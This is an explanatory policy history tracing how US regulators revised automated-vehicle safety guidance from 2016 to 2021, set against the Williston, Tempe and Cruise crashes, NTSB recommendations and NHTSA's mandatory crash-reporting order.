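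In May 2017 Trump ordered all federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, according to a NIST release reprinted by EMSNow as *NIST Releases Version 1.1 of its Popular Cybersecurity Framework* (2018). The order was itself the new administration's decision to keep the framework, so it can't explain why the framework survived the first change of administration. It may well have helped the framework survive the second, in 2021, because by then agencies had been required to use it for more than three years, and replacing the core would have disrupted their work as well as that of companies.

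### Whether it reduces breaches

A framework can last because it is convenient, whether or not it prevents attacks. The usual evidence of success is how many organisations use it. According to a 2018 news report, *NIST Releases Update to Cybersecurity Framework*, the research company Gartner found that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and expected 50% to use it by 2020. Even if that forecast came true, it would not show whether the framework reduced breaches.

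Users have raised this problem. In 2017, one respondent complained that companies had no independent way to measure how much a security control had reduced their risk, and asked for case studies from firms of different sizes and sectors. In its comments on version 1.1, the Internet Security Alliance said that NIST should begin by addressing how effective version 1.0 had been.

Such a study would be hard to do well. Firms that adopt the framework may have larger security budgets than firms that don't, so a difference in their breach rates could be due to spending rather than the framework. The Detect function may also lead a company to notice attacks it would once have missed, so its recorded breaches may rise while its security improves. Two companies that both "use" the framework may also have chosen very different outcomes from it. Workshop participants told NIST that this flexibility made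 results difficult to compare.

The measurement section could have eased the last of these problems if companies had adopted common measures and let auditors check them. NIST kept the support of many users by cutting the section back, but gave up a possible source of evidence for later revisions.

Better incident records would help too, but companies have reasons to withhold them. At the 2017 workshop, the Department of Homeland Security described a project to collect data on cyber incidents, partly to help insurers measure risk. Participants in that session were reluctant to share such data, and one concern was that regulators would use it to sue or penalise them.

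## 2016–2017: the US policy on automated vehicles is replaced within a year

NHTSA replaced its 2016 policy on automated vehicles after 51 weeks, whereas NIST took four years to revise its Cybersecurity Framework for the first time and kept the core. The Obama administration published the NHTSA policy on 20 September 2016, and the Trump administration published its replacement on 12 September 2017. The election does not explain the whole revision, because NHTSA had already promised before the election to revise the policy within a year, and most of the policy's technical advice survived.

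Both documents use an automation scale from SAE International, which writes engineering standards. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human help within set conditions, such as one city in dry weather, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Level 3 or above.

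### The 2016 policy

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) has four parts:

- Guidance for companies on 15 safety topics.
- A model policy for states, covering test permits, registration, traffic law and insurance.
- A guide to NHTSA's existing powers, such as exempting a vehicle from a safety standard or ordering a recall.
- A discussion of new powers and tools that NHTSA might need, some of which only Congress could grant.

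For each automated system, a company would send NHTSA's lawyers a safety assessment letter. Beside each of the 15 topics, a company official would tick one of three answers (meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable) and sign. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before the company began testing a new automated feature on public roads, and wanted a new one after any significant update. For example, a company would have to send a new letter if an update let a car drive itself at 50 mph instead of 35, because that would change the system's operational design domain (the conditions it can handle).

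The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA's listed next steps included a rule to make it compulsory. The model state policy could also have given the guidance legal force by making compliance a condition of a state testing permit. Companies would certify in their permit applications that their vehicles followed the guidance, and the state could suspend permission if a company broke its own compliance plan. Yet NHTSA wrote in the same document that it did not intend states to codify the guidance as legal requirements, so a state official could have cited the policy for either course.

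The most far-reaching of the possible new powers was approval before sale, which would have given NHTSA leverage similar to the FDA's over medical device makers. NHTSA also discussed emergency orders to stop an imminent hazard. It suggested loosening the rules as well, by allowing it to exempt up to 5,000 vehicles a year from its standards for five years, instead of 2,500 a year for two years. It wrote that it was neither advocating nor opposing any of these ideas.

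NHTSA expected to publish the first revision within a year and later ones about once a year. It planned to draw on public comments, new data and "lessons learned from NHTSA investigations". It said it might revise sooner "if warranted by developments", but did not specify which developments would require an earlier revision. It considered a stricter rule for its binding test procedures, under which a provision would expire unless the agency justified it again with current information.

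### What changed in 2017

Elaine Chao, Trump's transportation secretary, released NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its 12 topics all come from the 2016 list. The descriptions in this table draw on the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview*, a set of fact sheets on the 2016 policy.

| Topic in 2016 | What the company should address | In 2017 |
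|---|---|---|
| System safety | Engineering practices that keep risks reasonable | Kept |
| Operational design domain | Where and when the system can operate | Kept |
| Object and event detection and response | How it perceives traffic and reacts | Kept |
| Fallback | What it does when something fails | Kept |
| Validation methods | How the company tests it | Kept |
| Human-machine interface | How it communicates with people in and around the vehicle | Kept |
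| Cybersecurity | How it resists hacking | Kept |
| Crashworthiness | How the vehicle protects its occupants | Kept |
| Post-crash behaviour | What it does after a crash, and how it returns to service | Kept |
| Data recording and sharing | What it records, and who can learn from it | Kept as "data recording" |
| Consumer education and training | How users learn its limits | Kept |
| Federal, state and local laws | How it obeys traffic law | Kept |
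| Privacy | How the company protects users' data | Endnote only |
| Ethical considerations | How it resolves conflicts between people's safety | Endnote only |
| Registration and certification | What the company tells NHTSA about the system | Dropped |

On privacy, NHTSA had asked companies in 2016 to explain what data they collected, offer owners choices and keep no more than they needed. It had also asked them to develop rules for ethical dilemmas openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. In the 2017 endnote, NHTSA called privacy and ethics important and referred readers to its website. NHTSA had also asked companies to register identifying information about their systems and suggested labels inside the vehicle to tell drivers what the system could do. It gave no reason for dropping registration.

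NHTSA also cut detail from some of the topics it kept. In 2016 it had asked companies to record near misses as well as crashes, and to plan how to share data with one another. In 2017 it still asked for records of crashes that injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, but it left out near misses and the sharing plan. Near misses matter for learning because a new technology will usually produce them long before it produces enough crashes to reveal a pattern. NHTSA also replaced a list of 28 driving skills, such as merging at low speed and yielding to pedestrians at crossings, with a citation to the research behind it.

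A few passages became more specific. The 2017 text suggests that after a crash the vehicle might shut off its fuel pump or move off the road. It also advises that a Level 3 system should keep managing the risk, for instance by slowing down or stopping, if it has no sign that the driver is ready to take over.

The bigger change was in what companies were to do with their answers:

| | 2016 policy | ADS 2.0 |
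|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Levels 3–5 and, in part, Level 2 | Levels 3–5 |
| Form | Letter to NHTSA | Self-assessment for the public |
| Timing | Four months before road tests | Before testing, with no need to delay |
| Answers for each topic | Meets, does not meet, not applicable | Considered, not applicable |
| Signature for each topic | Yes | No |
| Plan to make it compulsory | Yes | No |
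| New powers for NHTSA | Discussed | Not discussed |

A company can truthfully tick "considered" after a single meeting. Under the 2016 options, a company official at least had to say whether the company met the guidance. However, NHTSA now encouraged companies to explain their approach to consumers and states, who could compare the documents.

The 2017 guidance only partly reversed NHTSA's advice to states. As in 2016, NHTSA asked states to leave the design and performance of automated vehicles to the federal government. But NHTSA now "strongly encourages States not to codify" the guidance. It removed the certification that vehicles followed federal guidance from its model application, and it dropped its advice that any state rules on vehicle performance should build on that guidance. States could still ask to see a company's safety plan, but NHTSA no longer suggested that they might keep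 test vehicles out of school zones or check test drivers' criminal records.

NHTSA also advised states not to reserve testing for established vehicle manufacturers. It argued that no data showed that experience in making vehicles indicates an ability to test automation safely. That is a fair point against banning newcomers, but NHTSA also cited no data showing that newcomers were as safe.

Finally, NHTSA dropped its advice on Level 2, although by September 2017 this was the part of the policy with the clearest support from a real crash. In 2016 it had asked makers of Level 2 systems to send a letter too. It had warned them about complacency, in which a driver trusts the automation too much and stops supervising it, and suggested that a car could monitor its driver and move to a safe state if the driver was not paying enough attention. It had also told manufacturers to use available means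 to "communicate, monitor, and limit uses" of a system when they could expect drivers to use it in the wrong conditions.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. The car went under the semitrailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died.

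The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered away. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and it detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

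Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic. But the software let them turn it on elsewhere, including the road where the crash happened. The automatic emergency braking could not help, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path.

NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump took office. The decision to close it therefore came under the administration that had written the 2016 policy. The agency found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking. According to the NTSB, NHTSA had asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none said that their systems up to model year 2016 could brake for crossing traffic.

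The NTSB found that the probable causes of the crash were the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. Its investigators considered a hand on the wheel a poor sign of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

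The NTSB's findings are compatible with NHTSA's, because NHTSA examined whether the systems worked as designed, while the NTSB asked whether the design suited the way people behave. NHTSA's finding of no defect is also a weak argument for dropping the Level 2 advice. The agency can order a recall only if it finds a defect or a breach of a safety standard. If a system encourages overreliance but has no defect and breaches no standard, advice to its manufacturer is one of the few quick remedies left.

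Of the NTSB's seven new recommendations, three went to NHTSA:

- Develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems have safeguards limiting them to the conditions for which they were designed.
- See that new vehicles with automated controls record enough to show what the driver and the system did before a crash.
- Require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles that vehicles travel with automation switched on.

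Without knowing the miles driven, a regulator could count crashes but could not tell whether a system crashed more often than others. The board was asking for a tougher version of the advice on misuse that NHTSA had just dropped.

### The same day

The NTSB met on the Tesla crash on 12 September 2017, the day the U.S. Department of Transportation released ADS 2.0 (*U.S. DOT Releases New Automated Driving Systems Guidance*, 2017). Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB to Decide Sept. 12 on Tesla Crash's Cause* (2017) had announced the meeting by 24 August. On the day of the meeting, Lowy's *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash* (2017) reported that Autopilot's design limitations had played a major role in the crash.

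In *NTSB Finding That Tesla's Autopilot Played Key Role in Deadly Florida Crash* (2017), the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said the findings came an hour before the guidance and complained that NHTSA had ignored Level 2 systems. The group also reported that a NHTSA spokesman said at the launch that the agency had not yet reviewed the findings. The NTSB discussed the 2016 policy in its report as though it were still current.

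The final findings can't have shaped the text, because the U.S. Department of Transportation's web page *Automated Driving Systems* (2017) gives 6 September as the date of issue, six days before the board voted. But NHTSA had spent nearly seven months investigating the same crash, and the day before the meeting, Fortune (2017) reported that the board was expected to name Autopilot as a contributing factor. The department could have waited a few weeks. The shared date shows that it didn't think it needed the findings, though not that it wanted to avoid them.

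### Public comments or deregulation

In *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), the notice accompanying the new guidance, NHTSA wrote that it had built the guidance on written comments, public meetings, congressional hearings and developments in the states. It counted 160 unique comments. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* gives a total of 1,126, which presumably includes duplicates, and reports that many commenters asked NHTSA to clarify vague language.

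Their objections were reasonable. The 2016 policy contradicted itself on state law. An official was also meant to sign a letter stating whether the company met the guidance on ethics, though no test for that existed. A company that changed its software every few weeks might have had to send repeated letters. And if states had turned the guidance into law, companies could have faced legal penalties for not following text that NHTSA had written as broad advice.

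Another possible defense of the shorter list is that NHTSA lacked competence in the dropped topics, though it did not make this argument in the document. Its mission is to prevent deaths and injuries and to reduce the cost of crashes. The Federal Trade Commission has more experience with consumer privacy, and NHTSA had referred companies to that agency's guidance in 2016. The argument is less clear for ethics, because the choice of whom a car protects affects who gets hurt, but NHTSA had no agreed standard for judging companies' answers. The argument fails for registration, because NHTSA already collected identifying information from vehicle manufacturers and could hardly lack the competence to ask about their automated systems. At most, the registration request duplicated part of an existing rule.

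The new administration's stated aims support the case that politics directed the change. In the same notice, NHTSA promised that any regulatory initiative would "seek to remove regulatory barriers and burdens" that could unnecessarily hinder automated driving. A person briefed on the plan told Fortune that the new document would be less than half as long as the old one and less "burdensome". In the White House's *Driving Safety & Innovation on American Roadways* (2017), the administration promised that the policy would "ensure innovation" as well as increase safety.

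NHTSA also loosened or dropped nearly every request to companies that it changed. Carmakers, technology firms, public agencies, special interest groups and private citizens had all commented on the 2016 policy. If NHTSA had simply followed such a mixed set of comments, it would probably have tightened some requests and loosened others. Instead it removed the letter, the four-month wait, the Level 2 advice and the plan for a compulsory assessment all at once. A critic quoted in *Trump administration unveils guidelines on self-driving cars* (2017) said that the new guidance would turn public roads into "private laboratories for robot cars".

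The 2016 list of next steps shows that, before the election, NHTSA intended to make the letter compulsory and to consider compulsory registration of companies testing automated vehicles. NHTSA had permission to collect the information it requested in 2016 but decided to ask for something else. According to an endnote in ADS 2.0, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal requests for information, had cleared the 2016 request through August 2018.

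Pending legislation in Congress is a third possible explanation, at least for the advice to states. In early September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would override some state limits on self-driving cars (Minott, 2017, *Self-Driving Car Legislation*). Chao described the new guidance as in line with the pending legislation (Transport Topics, 2017). The bill had support from both parties, and the Obama administration had also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, so a Democratic administration might have given states similar advice. But the bill was not yet law, so it didn't oblige NHTSA to change anything.

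### Applying the four tests

The timing fits both a political explanation and a scheduled one. The replacement came in September 2017, eight months after the presidential inauguration, and NHTSA had promised a new version by then. The schedule explains the release date but not why NHTSA abandoned its plan for a compulsory letter.

The stated reasons for the change are public comments, research and the removal of barriers. NHTSA says it selected the 12 topics based on research by universities, the Transportation Research Board and its own staff, but it cites no finding that made the other three unnecessary. The document's safety statistics concern human drivers: deaths on US roads rose by more than 7.2% in 2015, and human error was the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes. These figures are a reason to want automated vehicles that work, but they can't show what a regulator should ask the companies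 building them.

The 2016 requests also had little evidence behind them. Nobody knew whether a signed letter would prevent crashes, because nobody had tried it. When NHTSA dropped the letter, it replaced one administration's judgement about precaution with another's, without first testing whether the letter worked.

The changes in ADS 2.0 match the incidents least well at Level 2. NHTSA names no crash in the document, and its cuts go against the main lesson of the Williston crash, which it had investigated. The 2016 advice on complacency appeared four months after that crash and fitted it closely, though NHTSA took its definition of complacency from a 1997 paper and may have been considering the advice before the crash. ADS 2.0 adds a passage on unresponsive drivers at Level 3, which addresses a related danger. But NHTSA had already asked companies in 2016 to prepare for drivers who failed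 to take over, and the new passage does not cover Level 2 cars like the one at Williston.

The survival test supports the 2016 policy more than its replacement. The Trump administration could have discarded its predecessor's list, but it kept 12 of the 15 topics, often with the same wording, so those topics probably rest on engineering judgement that both parties accepted. The evidence on the cuts is less clear. Joe Biden's administration left ADS 2.0 in place and ordered companies to report crashes instead, and NHTSA began planning a successor only later. That could mean that dropping the letter did little harm, or that officials who could demand crash reports saw little point in reviving it.

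## 2018–2020: a fatal test crash and versions 3.0 and 4.0

Six months after ADS 2.0 came out, an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash produced detailed evidence of how a company could test an automated driving system badly, and in response the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. The Department of Transportation published two more versions of its policy, in October 2018 and January 2020, which kept the self-assessment voluntary and devoted increasing space to the government's own aims.

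### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the SUV with its own experimental automated driving system, which was driving at the time. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

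| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
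| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it did not predict that Herzberg would cross in front of the SUV. It might not have predicted this even if it had classified her correctly, because it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking them as a pedestrian for a while.

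The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gently. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

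Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

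The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the board called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. NHTSA had warned Level 2 manufacturers about that danger in 2016.

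The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one, whereas GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The division rarely checked footage from the camera pointed at the operator. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as factors.

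ADS 2.0 already included topics that covered several of these failures, such as detecting and responding to objects. On operator attention, however, NHTSA had only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate". Uber could have truthfully answered that it had a camera in every vehicle without revealing how seldom anyone looked at the recordings.

After the crash, Uber stopped road tests for nine months and published its self-assessment in November 2018. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each vehicle, monitored the driver's attention in real time, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is a weak test because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

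Pennsylvania's response to the crash is a clear case of regulatory learning in a voluntary scheme. The state published guidance in July 2018, within four months of the crash, and its officials told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced it. The state asked developers in the guidance how they would deal with inattentive operators. For tests above 25 mph, it called for a second person in the front or extra training for a single operator. Pennsylvania had set up its task force in 2016, so the crash did not start the work, but these passages closely match what happened in the crash.

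### Version 3.0

The Tempe crash had much less influence on the federal document that followed in October 2018. Transportation secretary Elaine Chao had presented the document's six principles at a summit in March, the month of the crash. Smart Cities Dive reported that a draft already covered mass transit, rail and trucking at that point. So the crash is unlikely to have shaped the principles or the wider scope.

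NHTSA was the main author of the first two versions, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Unveils Ambitious Multimodal Automation Initiative, Automated Vehicles 3.0*. For the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, known as AV 3.0, Chao also brought in the agencies responsible for trucks and buses, public transit, and highways. The department wrote that AV 3.0 "builds upon — but does not replace" ADS 2.0, so the 12 safety topics and the voluntary self-assessment still applied.

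Much of the new material concerned what the government would do. NHTSA's press release, *U.S. Department of Transportation Releases 'Preparing for the Future of Transportation'*, listed plans to speed up exemptions from vehicle safety standards, look for gaps in the trucking rules and update the national manual on road signs and signals. NHTSA also planned to propose exceptions to standards that make sense only for a human driver, such as those on mirrors and pedals.

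The department also stopped recognising ten official proving grounds for automated vehicles, which the Obama administration had named on 19 January 2017, its last full day in office. It said that companies were now testing in many places and that it did not want "to pick winners and losers". The department was judging what role the government should play in a market, without evidence that the sites had made testing more or less safe.

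Chao's letter, the executive summary and the introduction on safety do not mention the Tempe crash. Two other passages might reflect it. In one, the department suggested that future standards could test how a system handles pedestrians "who may not always adhere to the traffic laws", a problem close to the one Uber's software mishandled. In the other, it suggested that states consider requirements for the drivers of test vehicles, though the NTSB complained that the department gave no specific examples. The first passage concerned future rules and the second was addressed to states, so the department did not tell developers to change how they tested in either one.

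The department did give a reason for leaving testers alone. It accepted that companies must deal with reasonable risks, but wrote that holding up tests until every risk was gone would delay a worldwide reduction in crashes. If automated vehicles turn out to be much safer than human drivers, people will die because of each year of delay. But careless testing also causes delay. After the Tempe crash, Uber's whole fleet was off public roads for nine months, and the company permanently closed its Tempe test operation. Using a second operator and a monitored camera would have delayed testing far less.

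### What the self-assessments contained

By the time of its Tempe report in November 2019, the NTSB had counted 16 companies with published self-assessments. California alone had issued test permits to 62 developers by January of that year. The two lists don't cover quite the same companies, so they give only a rough idea of how many had not published one. The board found that the assessments varied considerably in detail and in the topics they covered. It attributed this to brief guidance, voluntary submission and the lack of any federal evaluation.

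NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a later filing to renew its permission to collect the assessments, describes them as high-level summaries that would support public trust and let companies "showcase their approach to safety" without revealing trade secrets. NHTSA did not mean them to serve as proof of safety. A company writing to showcase its approach has little reason to disclose weaknesses, such as rarely checking its camera footage.

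NHTSA did use the assessments in research meetings with developers, and some states reviewed them before issuing test permits. Pennsylvania accepted a self-assessment in place of its own risk plan, and two developers chose this option. But interest was lower than NHTSA had expected, and in the same filing the agency cut its forecast from 20 new assessments a year to four. It estimated that each would take 600 hours to produce.

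The NTSB made two recommendations to NHTSA:

- Require every company that tests a developmental automated driving system on public roads, or intends to, to submit a self-assessment.
- Set up a process for evaluating the assessments on a continuing basis, and decide whether each plan includes appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the operator.

The first recommendation resembled NHTSA's 2016 plan to make the safety letter compulsory. The second went further and would have required the agency to judge the answers. The board also urged Arizona to make companies apply before testing and to have experts review the applications. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but had not changed its rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

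### Version 4.0

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to NHTSA on 11 December and asked for a reply within 90 days. Four weeks later, before NHTSA had answered, Chao released the next version of the policy.

The White House's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, wrote AV 4.0 jointly with the department, and the US chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, signed the opening letter with Chao. The National Science & Technology Council and U.S. Department of Transportation's *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies* (2020) gives its purpose as documenting "a sample of U.S. Government investments and resources" in support of American leadership.

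The council expanded the six principles to ten:

| AV 3.0 | AV 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Prioritise safety | Prioritise safety |
| Remain technology neutral | Remain technology neutral |
| Modernise regulations | Modernise regulations |
| Encourage consistent rules and operating conditions | Promote consistent standards and policies; ensure a consistent federal approach |
| Protect and enhance Americans' freedoms | Enhance mobility and accessibility |
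| Prepare proactively for automation | No separate principle |
| None | Emphasise security and cybersecurity |
| None | Ensure privacy and data security |
| None | Protect American innovation and creativity |
| None | Improve effects on the whole transport system |

Privacy, which NHTSA had moved to an endnote in 2017, returned and now explicitly covered pedestrians whose data a vehicle might collect. This time the government made a promise about its own actions, whereas the 2016 policy had made requests of companies.

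The same shift appears across the series. NHTSA's later filing, which restated the safety topics of ADS 2.0, encouraged companies or "entities" to do something about 20 times in the first seven topics. In AV 3.0, the chapter on the private sector takes up about 10 of 44 pages, compared with 13 for the federal government. In AV 4.0, federal programmes and activities fill about 31 of 37 pages. The part addressed to innovators is about two pages long and lists sources of government help, such as federal laboratories and small-business support. The ten principles use the phrase "the U.S. Government will" 17 times and contain no requests to companies.

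The inventory covers 38 federal departments, agencies and offices. It includes an automated tractor that will measure wheat for plant breeders, possible trials in national parks, and research on quantum computing. Connected Automated Driving's *A report on ensuring leadership in automated vehicle technologies in the US* (2020), an article on a European website, also describes AV 4.0 as doing more to affirm the government's position than earlier versions, which had focused on guidance.

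The inventory also has an entry on the NTSB, which praises the board's investigations because they could strengthen public confidence that "failures are taken seriously and corrected". The entry mentions neither the Tempe crash nor the two recommendations that NHTSA had received the month before. The drafting may have been nearly complete when the recommendations arrived, but the crash had happened almost 22 months before publication.

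Changes in authorship explain this drift better than a change of administration, since the same president and transportation secretary were in office for versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0. NHTSA deals with road safety, while the department also has to consider freight and transit, and a White House council has to consider trade, patents and research budgets. As responsibility for the series moved up the government, its content came to reflect the concerns of those in charge. The change came from political direction, without an election or any new evidence about safety, but it did help developers, who could now find out which of 38 federal bodies dealt with their problem.

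### The case for waiting

In its reply of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to require the assessments. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and it considered the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the recommendations when understanding had improved. It also noted that its advice in ADS 2.0 was still available to developers. The page counts therefore do not prove that the government had withdrawn its safety advice, although NHTSA had not updated that advice in light of the crash.

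NHTSA asked the board to record both recommendations as "Open-Acceptable", a status the board had given to an earlier recommendation to carmakers about keeping drivers attentive. Most of those carmakers had described plans or work in progress. NHTSA described research and discussion but declined to take the specific action the board wanted.

The lack of consensus is a better objection to evaluating the reports than to collecting them. NHTSA could have required every tester to submit a report and evaluated the reports later. It would at least have learned who was testing and what they claimed to do. The NTSB agreed that a standard for finished automated vehicles would be hard to write, but thought a framework for testing was attainable, a distinction NHTSA's letter did not address. Checking whether a company supervises its operators is ordinary safety management, and it does not require solving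 the open technical problem of measuring how well software recognises pedestrians. Pennsylvania was already doing something similar. All six developers testing there had applied for its voluntary permit, and the state had asked each for more information before approving its application.

NHTSA's caution had some support, however. No comprehensive study had measured whether state rules like Pennsylvania's made testing safer. California's experience also showed how a poorly chosen requirement can backfire. The state required companies to report each year how often the system handed control back to the operator or the operator took over. Critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by leaving the software in control in riskier situations.

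### The December 2020 notice

In December 2020, nine months after the letter, NHTSA (2020) asked the public how it should build a safety framework for automated driving systems. It used an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency collects views before drafting a rule. The agency called this a significant departure from its earlier regulatory notices, which had mostly dealt with unusual vehicle designs, such as cars without steering wheels, rather than how well the system drives.

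NHTSA proposed to concentrate on four functions: sensing (receiving information about the system's surroundings), perception (detecting and categorising what is there), planning (choosing a response) and control (carrying out that response). At Tempe, sensing worked, since Uber's sensors picked up Herzberg in good time. The software failed at perception when it kept reclassifying her, and at planning when it discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking.

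The framework would combine process and engineering measures. The process measures would cover how a company finds and reduces risks during development, the area where the NTSB had found Uber weakest. The engineering measures would test the vehicle's performance against set thresholds.

The agency still thought it might be too early for a binding performance standard. To write one, it would need to know what to measure and what level to require, and a mistake could give the public false confidence or hold back better designs. It expected most automated vehicles to remain in testing for at least several years, though one company was already carrying passengers around Phoenix without a safety driver.

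NHTSA left open whether the framework would consist of guidance, regulation or both. The options included compulsory reporting, which the agency had rejected in March. Comments were due by 1 February 2021, 12 days after Joe Biden took office, so his administration would make the choice.

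## 2021–2026: crash reports become mandatory and the guidance is reopened

In June 2021 NHTSA began to require crash reports from companies with automated vehicles on the road. It used the reports to investigate companies and press them to issue recalls, but it did not reopen its 2017 safety guidance until July 2026.

On 11 January 2021, nine days before Joe Biden took office, the Trump administration's Department of Transportation published one more policy document, the Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan. Its goals were to promote collaboration and transparency, modernise regulation and prepare the transport system for automation. Like AV 4.0, it was mainly about what the government would do, and Biden's officials never wrote a version 5.0.

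### The Standing General Order

Unlike guidance, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) binds the companies named in it, under a statute that lets the agency demand reports "by general or special order". NHTSA served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software firms and robotaxi operators, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A company that reported late, incompletely or untruthfully risked a civil penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

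The companies had three main duties:

- They had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it, and update the report on the tenth day. This covered both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. A crash was serious if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle needed a tow, an air bag went off, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
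- They had to report any other crash involving an ADS by the 15th of the following month, however slight the damage.
- If they had no such crashes and no updates, they had to file a monthly report confirming this.

A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company could not leave one out because the system had handed control back just before impact. A vehicle could also be "involved" without touching anything, for instance if it braked so sharply that one car behind it ran into another. Companies had to report allegations they had not verified, including those they read in the news.

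Before 2021, companies had no duty to report crashes involving vehicle automation to NHTSA. According to the agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it learned of these crashes from the media, from police and other local bodies, or from companies that chose to report them. NHTSA could easily miss a crash that the media didn't cover and the company didn't disclose.

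NHTSA asked the White House for emergency clearance to collect the reports. Its request, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, cited recent crashes that had caused deaths and serious injuries. The order came five months after the presidency changed parties, so the timing test points to politics. The new leadership was probably readier to use a power the agency already had, and the deaths gave it a reason. But NHTSA had already listed compulsory reporting as an option in its December 2020 notice, under Trump, and the NTSB had recommended it in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA left out one part of the NTSB's recommendation, and companies still don't have to report the miles that vehicles travel with automation switched on.

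NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, required companies to use an online portal but made no substantive changes. The second, which took effect in May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and a new definition of when a system is "engaged". Walters and Watkins (2023), two lawyers who summarised it for clients, wrote that it addressed industry concerns. The third, in April 2025, reduced the requirements the most and accompanied a new administration's policy.

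### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, as required, but its first reports left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software behaved after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.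 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

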